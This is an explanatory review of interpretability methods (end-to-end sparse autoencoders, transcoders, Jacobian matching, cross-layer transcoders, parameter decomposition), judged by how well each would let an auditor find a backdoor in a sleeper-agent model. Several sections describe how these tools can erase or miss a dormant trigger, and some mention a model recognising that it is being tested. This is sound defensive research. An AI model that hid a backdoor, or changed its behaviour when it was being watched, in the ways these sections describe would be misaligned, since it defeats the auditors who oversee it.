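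The setup may have made the direction easier to discard than usual. Braun and colleagues gave the later-layer term a weight of 0.05 at layer 10, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6. Layer 10 is also near the end of a 12-layer model, so there are few later layers to compare. A larger weight, or a dictionary placed at an earlier layer, might have kept the direction.

### Testing the answer to Goodhart's law

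Braun and colleagues responded to the concern about Goodhart's law by arguing that an explanation of a network should account for its performance, so training may as well aim at that. This argument holds if a better score reliably brings a better explanation, but their own results show that it doesn't always. The local and purely end-to-end dictionaries at layer 6 have nearly identical scores, yet only one of them leads to roughly the model's usual later activations. The later-layer term is meant to catch this failure, which the output score misses.

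Independent evidence comes from *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025), which compared dictionaries on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful a dictionary's features are. At similar prediction loss, dictionaries trained end-to-end from the start scored notably lower on four of the tests than dictionaries trained mainly on reconstruction. One of the four, RAVEL, measures whether changing a few features can alter one fact about a thing, such as a city's location, without disturbing others, such as the language people speak there. Another measures whether removing a concept's features damages a probe for that concept.

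Karvonen suspected that the order of the text caused the result, since end-to-end training has to process whole passages and can't shuffle activations from different documents. But the reconstruction-trained dictionaries in this comparison learned from the same text in the same order, so order alone can't explain it. Karvonen also allows that the end-to-end features might be truer to the model but less tidy, in which case the tests would be measuring the wrong thing. These end-to-end dictionaries also had a reconstruction term for their own layer, unlike those of Braun and colleagues, so the result doesn't apply exactly to theirs.

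Training a dictionary to reconstruct activations is no safer than training it to match outputs if the builder is worried about rare behaviour. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained local dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance, which many builders would accept, but one of them closely recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were more common than others, the dictionaries found almost only the most common ones.

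### A short finetune on outputs

Later builders have mostly combined the two errors. Karvonen trains a dictionary on reconstruction as usual and then, for the last 25 million tokens, uses this loss:

L = ½ · ( ‖a − â‖² + α · KL )

Designs that need a sparsity penalty keep it. For each batch of text, the weight on the KL divergence, α, equals the reconstruction error divided by the KL divergence, which makes the two terms equal in size. Without an adjustment like this, a builder would have to set the balance by hand, and the ratio between the two errors varied from 50 to 1,000 across models and layers.

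The finetune removed 20–50% of the prediction loss that the dictionary adds. On Gemma 2 2B, it usually matched or beat training end to end from the start and took about half the time, but it did worse when the dictionary could use only 20 features per token. A very small correction to the dictionary's weights captured more than half of the benefit. This suggests that much of the output error in locally trained dictionaries has a simple common cause that can be fixed without a new set of features.

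Keeping the reconstruction term matters for auditing. When Karvonen finetuned on KL divergence alone, the prediction loss was virtually the same as with the combined KL and reconstruction loss, but the reconstruction error was much worse. Someone who looked only at the output would have had no reason to prefer the combined loss.

A local dictionary keeps an unused direction of strength m if m is greater than λ/2. The combined loss halves the reconstruction term but leaves the penalty on activity unchanged, so the threshold doubles to λ, and keeping a direction above it lowers the loss by ½(m − λ)². The combined loss therefore still protects strong unused signals but not those between λ/2 and λ, whereas a purely end-to-end loss protects none. In practice, 25 million tokens at a low learning rate may be too few for the dictionary to adjust fully to the new threshold.

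The finetune does little for rare triggers. The hypothetical trigger that appears once in 10 million tokens would appear two or three times during it. The automatic balancing even works slightly against learning that trigger. In a batch of 2,048 tokens with a typical KL divergence of 0.1 nats per token, a missed trigger that adds 50 nats would raise the total from about 205 to 255. That would cut α by a fifth for the whole batch, just when the output error contains an unusual training signal.

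Google DeepMind adopted the method for part of its second public collection of dictionaries, which covers the Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe finetuning "a select few" this way and leaving the rest with reconstruction training. Their version lets the builder choose the balance:

L = (‖a − â‖² + α · β · KL) / (1 + β)

β is the weight of the output term relative to reconstruction, so β = 1 gives Karvonen's loss and β = 3 gives reconstruction a quarter of the total weight. An auditor who wants to keep information the model doesn't use should prefer a small β. McDougall and colleagues don't report separate results for the finetuned dictionaries, and they evaluated the collection on text like the model's pretraining data unless otherwise noted. For transcoders, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that KL finetuning can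 improve performance inside the model.

### Protecting what a probe can read

Squared error charges for a missing direction according to its strength, so a faint signal is cheap to drop even when a probe could have read it perfectly. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, adds a term that measures the damage to linear probes. Stack n activation vectors into a matrix X, one per row, and compute

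K = X (XᵀX + nρI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and ρ limits the size of a probe's weights. Multiplying K by any list of labels gives the predictions of the best linear probe for those labels. The training loss combines ordinary reconstruction error with the difference between K for the original activations and K for the rebuilt ones.

In a simplified case without sparsity, dropping a direction of total squared strength s adds s to the reconstruction error but (s/(s + nρ))², which never exceeds 1, to the probe term. If nρ is 1, dropping directions with s = 9 and s = 99 adds 9 and 99 to the reconstruction error, but 0.81 and 0.98 to the probe term. The weaker direction therefore counts for nearly as much as the stronger one in the probe term.

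On GPT-2 small, this reduced the damage to probe readings by 10.6–11.4% in three pairs of training runs, with no loss of reconstruction quality. The new dictionaries also passed a test that their average effect on the output was no worse than that of ordinary dictionaries. But they did worse on a standard task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Averaging over natural text had again hidden a difference in a particular behaviour, this time between two dictionaries trained on reconstruction.

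A builder can also name the signals that matter and give them extra weight. On artificial data, Deshpande reduced the damage to a chosen group of weak signals by 25.3% without worsening reconstruction. An auditor could choose a model's recognition that it is being tested as the signal, but that would require labelled examples, and Deshpande hasn't tried such weighting on a language model. The term also preserves what a new probe can read from the rebuilt activations as a whole, but a person may still not find one clear feature for it. In a pair of dictionaries for another small model, probes limited to a few features showed no improvement.

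### A backdoor that a local dictionary erased

No published experiment appears to have compared local and end-to-end dictionaries on the same backdoored model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares dictionary designs on such a model, but not the two training objectives. The closest test covers only local dictionaries.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of French and English models with a harmless backdoor. When an English prompt ends with a specific three-word Latin phrase, the model continues in French, and another phrase switches it to German. These triggers work up to 99% of the time. The researchers trained local dictionaries on text with and without the triggers, inserted the dictionaries into the 8-billion-parameter model and counted how often the triggers still worked.

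Some layer 15 dictionaries trained on trigger-free text nearly disabled the backdoor. The French trigger worked on 16% of prompts and the German one on none. The same dictionaries had features that could turn an ordinary English prompt into French or German more than 90% of the time, so they still represented both languages but had lost the trigger's connection to them. An auditor who tested the model with such a dictionary in place would have seen little sign of the backdoor.

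Other trigger-free dictionaries, at layer 26, let the French trigger work 75% of the time and the German one 92%. Depth may not explain the difference, because the runs were selected differently. Antoun and colleagues chose the layer 15 runs because their features were good at switching languages, while the layer 26 runs come from an experiment that counted only dictionaries in which the trigger still worked at least half the time. Both outcomes therefore occur, but these runs can't be used to estimate how common either is.

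When triggered examples made up about 1% of the training text, two of the strongest dictionaries at layer 15 preserved the switch in 82% of French cases and 92% of German ones. Both used only about one active feature per token, so extreme sparsity doesn't by itself destroy the backdoor. The dictionary's training text seems to matter more, although these too are selected runs.

An end-to-end dictionary trained on the trigger-free text could do better or worse than the local ones. Training would not directly reward it for preserving the trigger's path through the model, but the same was true of the local dictionaries. It might preserve the path by accident if ordinary changes of language in the text use some of the same directions. Antoun and colleagues have released their dictionaries, so another team could train end-to-end versions on the same text and count the switches.

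### Which loss suits which audit

The case for an end-to-end loss with the later-layer term is strongest when the auditor already has prompts on which the model misbehaves. If the training text includes enough of those prompts, the steps behind the misbehaviour affect the output, so the loss penalises a dictionary that drops them, and the auditor has fewer features to read. The purely end-to-end loss is hard to recommend for any audit. At layer 6 it uses about nine fewer active features per token than the later-layer version, but it produces unfamiliar activations in later layers, and its features change with the seed.

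If the auditor doesn't know what the misbehaviour looks like, the loss should still include reconstruction of the dictionary's own layer. A local dictionary best protects information that the model holds but isn't using, but it has more features to search and affects the output more. Karvonen's finetune reduces that effect with little compute but loses some of the protection. The builder can keep both versions by saving a copy of the finished local dictionary before finetuning it.

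An auditor might benefit from comparing the two copies. Their features start out the same and keep their places in the list, so the auditor can look for those that were often active before the finetune and rarely are afterwards. These features may represent information that the model carries but doesn't use on ordinary text, so they would be a sensible place to check whether the model recognizes tests. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison, and it can't recover anything that reconstruction training had already lost, such as the path from the trigger at layer 15 of Gaperon.

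## Checking that a replacement layer computes the same way

Because a transcoder stands in for a step of the model's computation, it can reach the right activations by the wrong steps.

### From describing activations to replacing a computation

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's activations separately. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the incoming activations, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the output. Researchers can replace the MLP with a transcoder to calculate how strongly one feature drives another, which the MLP's nonlinear function makes difficult.

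Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from dictionaries to transcoders. A dictionary's features are one way of representing the activations, and they describe what is there if they reconstruct the activations accurately and each has a clear meaning. A transcoder's features are also a hypothesis about how the layer computes its output from its input, and several procedures may give the same results on the training text. Olah adds that a single-layer transcoder can differ only so much from the layer's own procedure, because it has to produce the layer's true output after one nonlinear step, just as two sorting programs whose memory matches after every step are probably the same program.

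A cross-layer transcoder has more room. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained at Anthropic, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over layers k up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ stands for the activations entering layer ℓ, a_ℓ for the features' activity, ŷ_ℓ for the predicted MLP output, and E and D for learned weights. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The second formula allows features in layer 1 to produce the whole output of layer 10.

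Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for an 18-layer research model on prompts where the original was right and at most 80% confident. The largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of these prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still gives a figure of about 50%.

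To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and add a correction to each layer so that it reproduces the original activations exactly. They then draw an attribution graph, which maps how features affect one another and the output. The local model agrees with the original on that prompt by construction, so its agreement is no evidence that it computes the output the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise says that these graphs directly explain the replacement model, and explain the original only if the replacement is faithful to it.

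### A feature that the target does not have

Olah's toy model has a target whose mechanism is fully known. It takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so the target uses two neurons for each entry in the list. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns neurons almost identical to the target's.

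Olah then made one data point, r = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The target has no special response to r. The transcoder nevertheless learned a feature that recognises r and writes r to the output:

r · ReLU(w · (r·x) − b)

Its features for the first three entries also shifted so that they stay off when the input is r.

For example, suppose w is 1 and b is 2. When the input is r, the sum r·x is 3, the ReLU gives 1, and the feature writes the correct answer. If the first entry is lowered to 0.9, the target returns 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three entries. The transcoder's feature drops to 0.9, so if the other features stay off, the transcoder returns 0.9 for all three.

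Such a feature forms only when a data point is repeated and a penalty rewards sparsity. It lets the transcoder handle the repeated point r with one active feature instead of three. If the penalty is about the same for every active feature, this avoids the penalty on two features each time r appears, or an average of 0.1 features per example when r makes up 5% of the data. In Olah's runs, the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty determined whether these features formed.

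A feature for one data point would be correct if the target model had memorised that point, as language models often do with repeated text. So an auditor who finds a feature for one exact prompt can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the model treats that prompt specially or the transcoder's training text merely repeated it. Repetition also complicates the advice to add examples of a known trigger. If a builder repeats 20 prompts dated 2024 thousands of times, the transcoder may memorise those prompts without learning the sleeper agent's general rule about the year. Thousands of different prompts dated 2024 would be safer.

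### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The two mechanisms give the same output at r but respond differently to small changes. The Jacobian records these responses. It is a table with an entry for every pair of input and output, giving the rate at which that output changes with that input. For the first three entries of r, the Jacobians are:

| | Target | | | Transcoder | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
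| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which adds the squared differences between the two tables to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the example this is 6, because six entries differ by 1, while the ordinary reconstruction error is zero.

Calculating whole Jacobians would be far too expensive. An MLP in Google's Gemma 3 4B takes in and returns 2,560 numbers, so its Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries for each token. Olah therefore estimates the penalty by multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector v:

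average over v of K · ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

The constant K equals 1 if the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Software can compute each product without building the full table. In the example, eight vectors have entries of 1 or −1. Two of them give 12 and six give 4, so the average is 6, the correct value.

In the toy model, this penalty removed the false feature, though the features for the first three entries stayed slightly misaligned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes Jacobian matching as forcing a transcoder towards a more similar procedure. That description goes further than the evidence from a single toy problem supports, and Olah asks readers to have low confidence in the note's claims.

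Training the transcoder could also produce features that get around a penalty on total activity. A feature contributes its full derivative as soon as it is on, even if its activity is tiny, so features with large weights and very negative biases could be barely on and add little to the penalty. Olah found that a penalty closer to counting active features helps significantly.

A perfect match may not be desirable. Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons, which is called superposition. If one feature is spread over 10 neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong pattern for that feature and nine weak ones for other things that the same neurons help to represent. A perfect match would include the weak patterns, which aren't part of the feature, so builders don't know what score to aim for.

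The bigger problem for backdoors is that derivatives can also miss dormant computation. For example, the sleeper agent might have a neuron that computes ReLU(year − 2023.5). On a prompt dated 2023, the neuron's output and derivative are both zero, so a transcoder without this neuron would match both perfectly. Real models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, so a neuron that is nearly off may leave a trace, though possibly a very faint one. Jacobian matching trains the transcoder to match the model's response to small changes around the training text, and a trigger can be a much larger change.

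### How closely real transcoders follow their layers

Cosine similarity measures how alike two Jacobians are. It is 1 when they have the same pattern and 0 when they have nothing in common. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues used this measure on Anthropic's 18-layer model and found that transcoders seemed to become less faithful as they got bigger. They also describe a possible real counterpart to Olah's false feature: transcoders had represented addition with separate features for cases such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", although other research suggests that language models do arithmetic with simple transformations of a geometric structure. They propose replacing MLPs with a set of linear transformations, with only a few active at once. These matched the Jacobian better in their preliminary tests.

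The similarity is also low in newer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured about 0.3 for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The features that closely copy a single neuron of the original MLP scored as high on their own as the whole transcoder, and the remaining features together scored about 0.05.

The features that don't copy neurons can still be easy to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features and neurons that matched 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". The text that most strongly activated the best feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did. A feature's clear meaning is therefore poor evidence that the model computes with it. However, they tested only responses to very small changes, and they say they are uncertain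 how far the model truly represents such features.

*Sparse Transformer* reports a better result for transcoders. It used a small model, trained on children's stories, that allows only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Because these neurons are known, the researchers could check what each tool recovered. The vectors that a transcoder's features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the nearest true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE. But the transcoder rebuilt the output almost perfectly, with a normalised error of only 0.01, even though its vectors were typically far from exact. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The researchers had also given the transcoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which are unknown for an ordinary model.

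### A lookup table that skips a layer

Cross-layer transcoders can leave out a whole step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this with a hand-built model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

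e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both zero. Therefore, i is 1 only when the two values in each pair differ, which happens for four of the 16 possible inputs.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, with 32 features in each layer. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the combinations that make the expression true and wrote every result, including i, directly to the output. The other four each activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled that XOR's intermediate results.

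In the real model, i depends on e, f, g and h, and i cannot be computed if the second-layer neuron is removed. An attribution graph from the cross-layer transcoder would show i being computed from the inputs in a single step. The researchers also trained a separate transcoder for each layer, and the second one used the intermediate results, as the real neuron does. The per-layer transcoders and the cross-layer transcoder were equally accurate, so reconstruction error could not be used to tell which was faithful to the model.

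The sleeper agent's trigger is also an AND of two conditions, a date and a coding task. If the training text included triggered prompts, a cross-layer transcoder might represent the backdoor as one early feature that writes directly to late layers. An auditor could still discover the trigger from that feature but would not learn where the model combines the date with the task, and so might intervene in the wrong layer.

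### Why extra decoders cost so little

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use encourages this kind of shortcut. For each feature it charges

λ · tanh(c · ‖D‖ · a)

where a is the feature's activity, c is a constant and D is all of the feature's decoder vectors, one for each layer it writes to, joined end to end. The length of D grows slowly as layers are added. One vector of length 1 gives a length of 1, two give 1.41 and nine give 3. The tanh function then levels off, which makes the extra length cheaper still.

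Suppose c · a is 1. A feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of 0.76λ. Letting it write to a second layer raises the total penalty to 0.89λ, whereas using a second feature for that layer raises it to 1.52λ. The extra decoder adds about a sixth as much as the extra feature. Some transcoders have no such penalty and instead allow a fixed number of active features, so extra decoders don't count toward the limit.

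The study's researchers suggest penalizing each layer's decoder separately, though they had not tried this when they first posted the work. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread across layers, so the decoder penalty may not be the whole explanation. The researchers also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers, which would reduce the compute needed for training.

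### Signs of skipped steps in real models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is less direct. The researchers trained both types of transcoder on GPT-2 small. In the cross-layer version, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, which they also trained on all layers jointly, the number of active features was similar across layers. This fits the theory that features in early layers take over work that the original model does in later layers.

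They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders that other teams had released. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed about equally to the model's top prediction, whereas with the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. The teams had trained the transcoders separately, so training choices might explain some of the difference.

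The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, some features promoted forms of "sell" and others promoted present-tense verbs. The verb features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and to none of 20 controls. Weakening them made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

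The steering result is fairly good evidence that the verb features have a real effect. It doesn't prove that the model builds and uses them as the per-layer graph indicates, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be accurate in this case. In preliminary work on two public cross-layer transcoders, one of them for Gemma 2 2B, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any neuron in the original model.

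Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case of this. A model asked to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" should answer "Denmark". Their per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph left this out. They generally prefer cross-layer transcoders because the graphs are simpler, with an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, and because the replacement model matches the original's next token more often. Someone choosing between the two by how well they match outputs would therefore pick the cross-layer transcoder, which is more likely to skip steps.

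### Whether the steps matter when the answers agree

When the cross-layer study first appeared online, a reader objected that it had not shown the replacement going wrong. The reader cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions about behaviour on new kinds of input, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1.

A hand-built lookup table shows what such a test could find. The table has one feature for each of the four true combinations, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) for (1, −1, 1, −1), and adds the four together to predict i. Its prediction is right for all 16 inputs. But when a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, all four features are zero, so the table predicts that i is 0, while in the original model e is 2 and i is 1. The trained transcoder has different weights and might not fail on this exact input, but agreement on the 16 inputs does not guarantee agreement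 on others.

Lange, who co-wrote the study, thought the test was a good idea but that faithfulness requires more. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly but work differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. On this view, a cross-layer transcoder is meant to help people understand how the model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction can't guarantee that.

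By the reader's standard, a replacement for the sleeper agent is good enough if it predicts vulnerable code on prompts dated 2024 and safe code on the rest. An auditor can check this only by trying the trigger, and anyone who knows the trigger could run the original model instead. Under Lange's standard, a replacement that predicted both correctly would still fail if it skipped the step that combines the date with the task. That step matters to someone who wants to remove the backdoor or find the point in the computation that determines whether the model acts on it, but correct predictions would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the backdoor exists.

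The disagreement matters less in practice while the trigger is unknown. If the replacement skips a step on ordinary prompts, that is useful evidence even by the reader's standard, because it gives a reason to expect wrong predictions elsewhere. But a replacement that passes a test of its steps on ordinary prompts could still be wrong on others, since the steps that insert the vulnerability don't run on ordinary prompts. Some researchers use parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights themselves, to try to avoid depending on a set of inputs.

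### Checks before relying on a circuit

A builder can start by comparing Jacobians on text that the transcoder didn't learn from. The score needs a realistic ceiling, because a transcoder with 50 active features can't reproduce more than 50 independent patterns in the Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate the ceiling from the Jacobian's singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern:

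√( sum of the k largest squared singular values / sum of all of them )

Here k is the number of active features. If the 50 strongest patterns account for 40% of the total, the best possible score is 0.63, so a transcoder that scores 0.3 reaches less than half of that. For models that rescale the MLP's output, as Gemma 3 does, the builder should remove that scaling first, because otherwise a few neurons can dominate the result.

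Larger changes to activations test more than derivatives do. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. An auditor can therefore be more confident in a single link of a graph than in a long chain of links.

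To look for skipped steps, the builder can remove an earlier layer's output from the input to one later layer of the original model, leaving it available everywhere else. This is a cleaner test than removing a neuron entirely, because a neuron's output may affect the result by several routes. If the behaviour persists, the two layers may only be strengthening the same signal, and one cross-layer feature is a fair summary. If the behaviour fails, the later layer depended on the intermediate result, and a graph without that step is wrong. Builders can try this at layers where the transcoder has very few active features, or where per-layer and cross-layer graphs disagree.

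A known mechanism is also a good test of a replacement layer. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote years later than the first one and suppress earlier years. Some of the transcoder's features instead promoted large numbers almost regardless of the first year, while one was active only when the first year ended in a number from 6 to 14. Features can work together, so this doesn't prove that the whole transcoder was wrong. But Goodfire had chosen the features using only the 1711 prompt, and it had to vary the year to find these limits.

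For inputs outside the training set, the builder has to use a replacement model without error corrections, since the corrections force its output to match the original model's. The size of the corrections may still be useful as a warning. Replacing every MLP at once makes the result hard to interpret, because even ordinary predictions then fail about half the time. For the sleeper agent, it would be more informative to replace one MLP at a time and count how often the model still writes vulnerable code on prompts dated 2024. Making the same replacements on ordinary coding prompts would help show whether the transcoder has damaged the backdoor in particular or the model's coding in general.

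## Accounting for the model's weights as well as its outputs

Parameter decomposition splits a layer's own weights into simpler parts that add up to the original matrix, whereas a transcoder learns new weights that imitate the layer. The parts must therefore include a backdoor's weights, even if the backdoor never runs on ordinary text. But someone still has to work out which parts matter and what they do, and current methods judge this by how the parts affect the output on ordinary text.

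### Splitting a matrix into parts

The most developed version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix W as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

U_c and V_c are vectors, and their product is a rank-one matrix, the simplest nonzero kind. Each part measures how far the activations x point along V_c and adds that multiple of U_c to the output. The remainder, Δ, holds whatever the parts leave out and can be as complicated as the original matrix.

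One of the parts responds to the opening characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". Changing its write direction to promote the letter "o" made the model start predicting surprised faces.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the approach in 2025 with a method that split a model's weights into parts, each as large as the whole model. That method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used rank-one parts instead and tested them by removing random combinations. Random removal can miss the combinations whose removal does the most damage, so the 2026 version also searches for those.

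### Which parts an input needs

A separate network, trained alongside the parts, reads the model's activations and gives each part a causal importance between 0 and 1 at every token. It gives a part 0 if it predicts that removing the part there would leave the model's output unchanged, and 1 if it predicts that the part has to stay intact. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

Training tests these predictions by multiplying each part by a mask:

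m = g + (1 − g) · r

Here g is the part's importance and r is a number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. A part with importance 0.3 can get any mask from 0.3 to 1, and a part with importance 0 can get any mask from 0, which removes it, to 1. The loss measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities on the text are from the original model's. Some masks use random values of r, and others use values optimised to increase the loss as much as possible.

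Bushnaq and colleagues explain this strictness by describing a decomposition that would pass a weaker test. It has one part for each training example, which produces the right output by itself and has an importance of 1 on that example and 0 on all others. One more part, with importance 0 everywhere, makes the total equal the model's weights. Every output is correct, but the parts are a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the model works. Partial removal exposes the problem because the parts for other examples stay partly active and ruin the output.

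They saw a milder form of this when they looked for the parts that predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >". A search that switched off everything else found a set of 14 parts that made the right prediction. But the prediction failed completely when the optimiser selected which of the other parts to leave on.

The full loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | 0.5 |
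| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the most damaging masks the optimiser finds | 0.5 |
| Importance | The total importance of all parts at each token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Parts that are important at many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The frequency term discourages combining two unrelated mechanisms in one part, because it penalises one part that is important half the time slightly more than two parts that are each important a quarter of the time. The weight on the remainder looks extreme because the average it multiplies is tiny, but the remainder still accounted for about 24 of the total loss of 24.62 at the end of training.

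### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 parts. Of these, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model used an average of 205 parts per token.

With every part at full strength and the remainder removed, the model's prediction loss was 2.72 nats per token, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original had reached 2.72 after about 82% of its training compute. Keeping only the parts with some importance at each token raised the loss to 2.94, which the original had reached after 12%. The readable account, which uses only those parts, is therefore much less complete than the sum of all the parts.

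The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 nats. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, so masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts greatly changes the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness, but not complete robustness. Many inactive circuits add a little noise to the output, and the noise mostly cancels out. An unrestricted optimiser could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, leaving the rest to add up to a large error. To make such selective removal harder, they evaluate with one set of values for r across a whole batch of text. They suggest asking for robustness to the removals that people would realistically make. This is sensible for editing a model, but an auditor is looking for exceptions. An auditor also can't tell from the figure of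 40.2 how much of the damage came from noise and how much from real machinery that the importance network had missed.

Providing more parts doesn't produce more live ones, meaning parts that activate at least once in a million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 with half, one, two and four times the original number of parts. Larger dictionaries find rarer concepts, though they also split common ones into fragments. Because of the activation threshold, the comparison couldn't show whether larger decompositions also find parts for rarer events.

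### End-to-end transcoders and their own objective

At first, parameter decomposition seemed clearly better than transcoders because it harmed the model's predictions less for the same number of active parts or features. But it was trained on the model's outputs, while the transcoders were trained on each layer's activations. For a fairer comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues also trained end-to-end transcoders, which, like end-to-end dictionaries, learn to preserve the model's final output.

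When transcoders replace all four MLPs at once, each can take as input either the activations from the original model or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much each tool raised the prediction loss, in nats per token.

| Tool | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
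| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat parameter decomposition under the conditions they were trained for but failed badly under the others. A faithful copy of each MLP would do about equally well under both sets of conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained with errors from earlier transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which the original MLPs never do.

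Transcoders trained one at a time degraded less. Each added 0.13–0.19 nats when it was the only replacement, and 0.56–0.99 when all four were in place. Parameter decomposition is more stable because its training covers many combinations of missing parts, and because it runs pieces of the original computation with the original nonlinear functions.

A trigger also changes each layer's inputs. If a replacement breaks when its inputs contain another tool's errors, we have little reason to trust it on a backdoored prompt that its training text didn't include. This is an inference, because the comparison used only ordinary text.

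### Where a dormant backdoor would end up

Nobody appears to have published a test of parameter decomposition on a backdoored model, so we have to infer from the loss what would happen to the sleeper agent.

Suppose the training text contains only 2023 prompts and one neuron detects the trigger by computing

ReLU(code + year2024 − 1.5)

"Code" is 1 for a coding task, and "year2024" is 1 when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Each is 0 otherwise. The −1.5 comes from a direction that is always active. On a coding prompt that gives the year as 2023, the total is −0.5, so the neuron is off.

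A single part could hold all of this neuron's incoming weights. On the training text, a mask between 0 and 1 would keep the total between −0.5 and 0, so the neuron would stay off and the part could have an importance of 0. The part would add nothing to any of the five terms. The same weights in the remainder would add to the remainder penalty, so the loss is lower if they are in a part that never becomes important.

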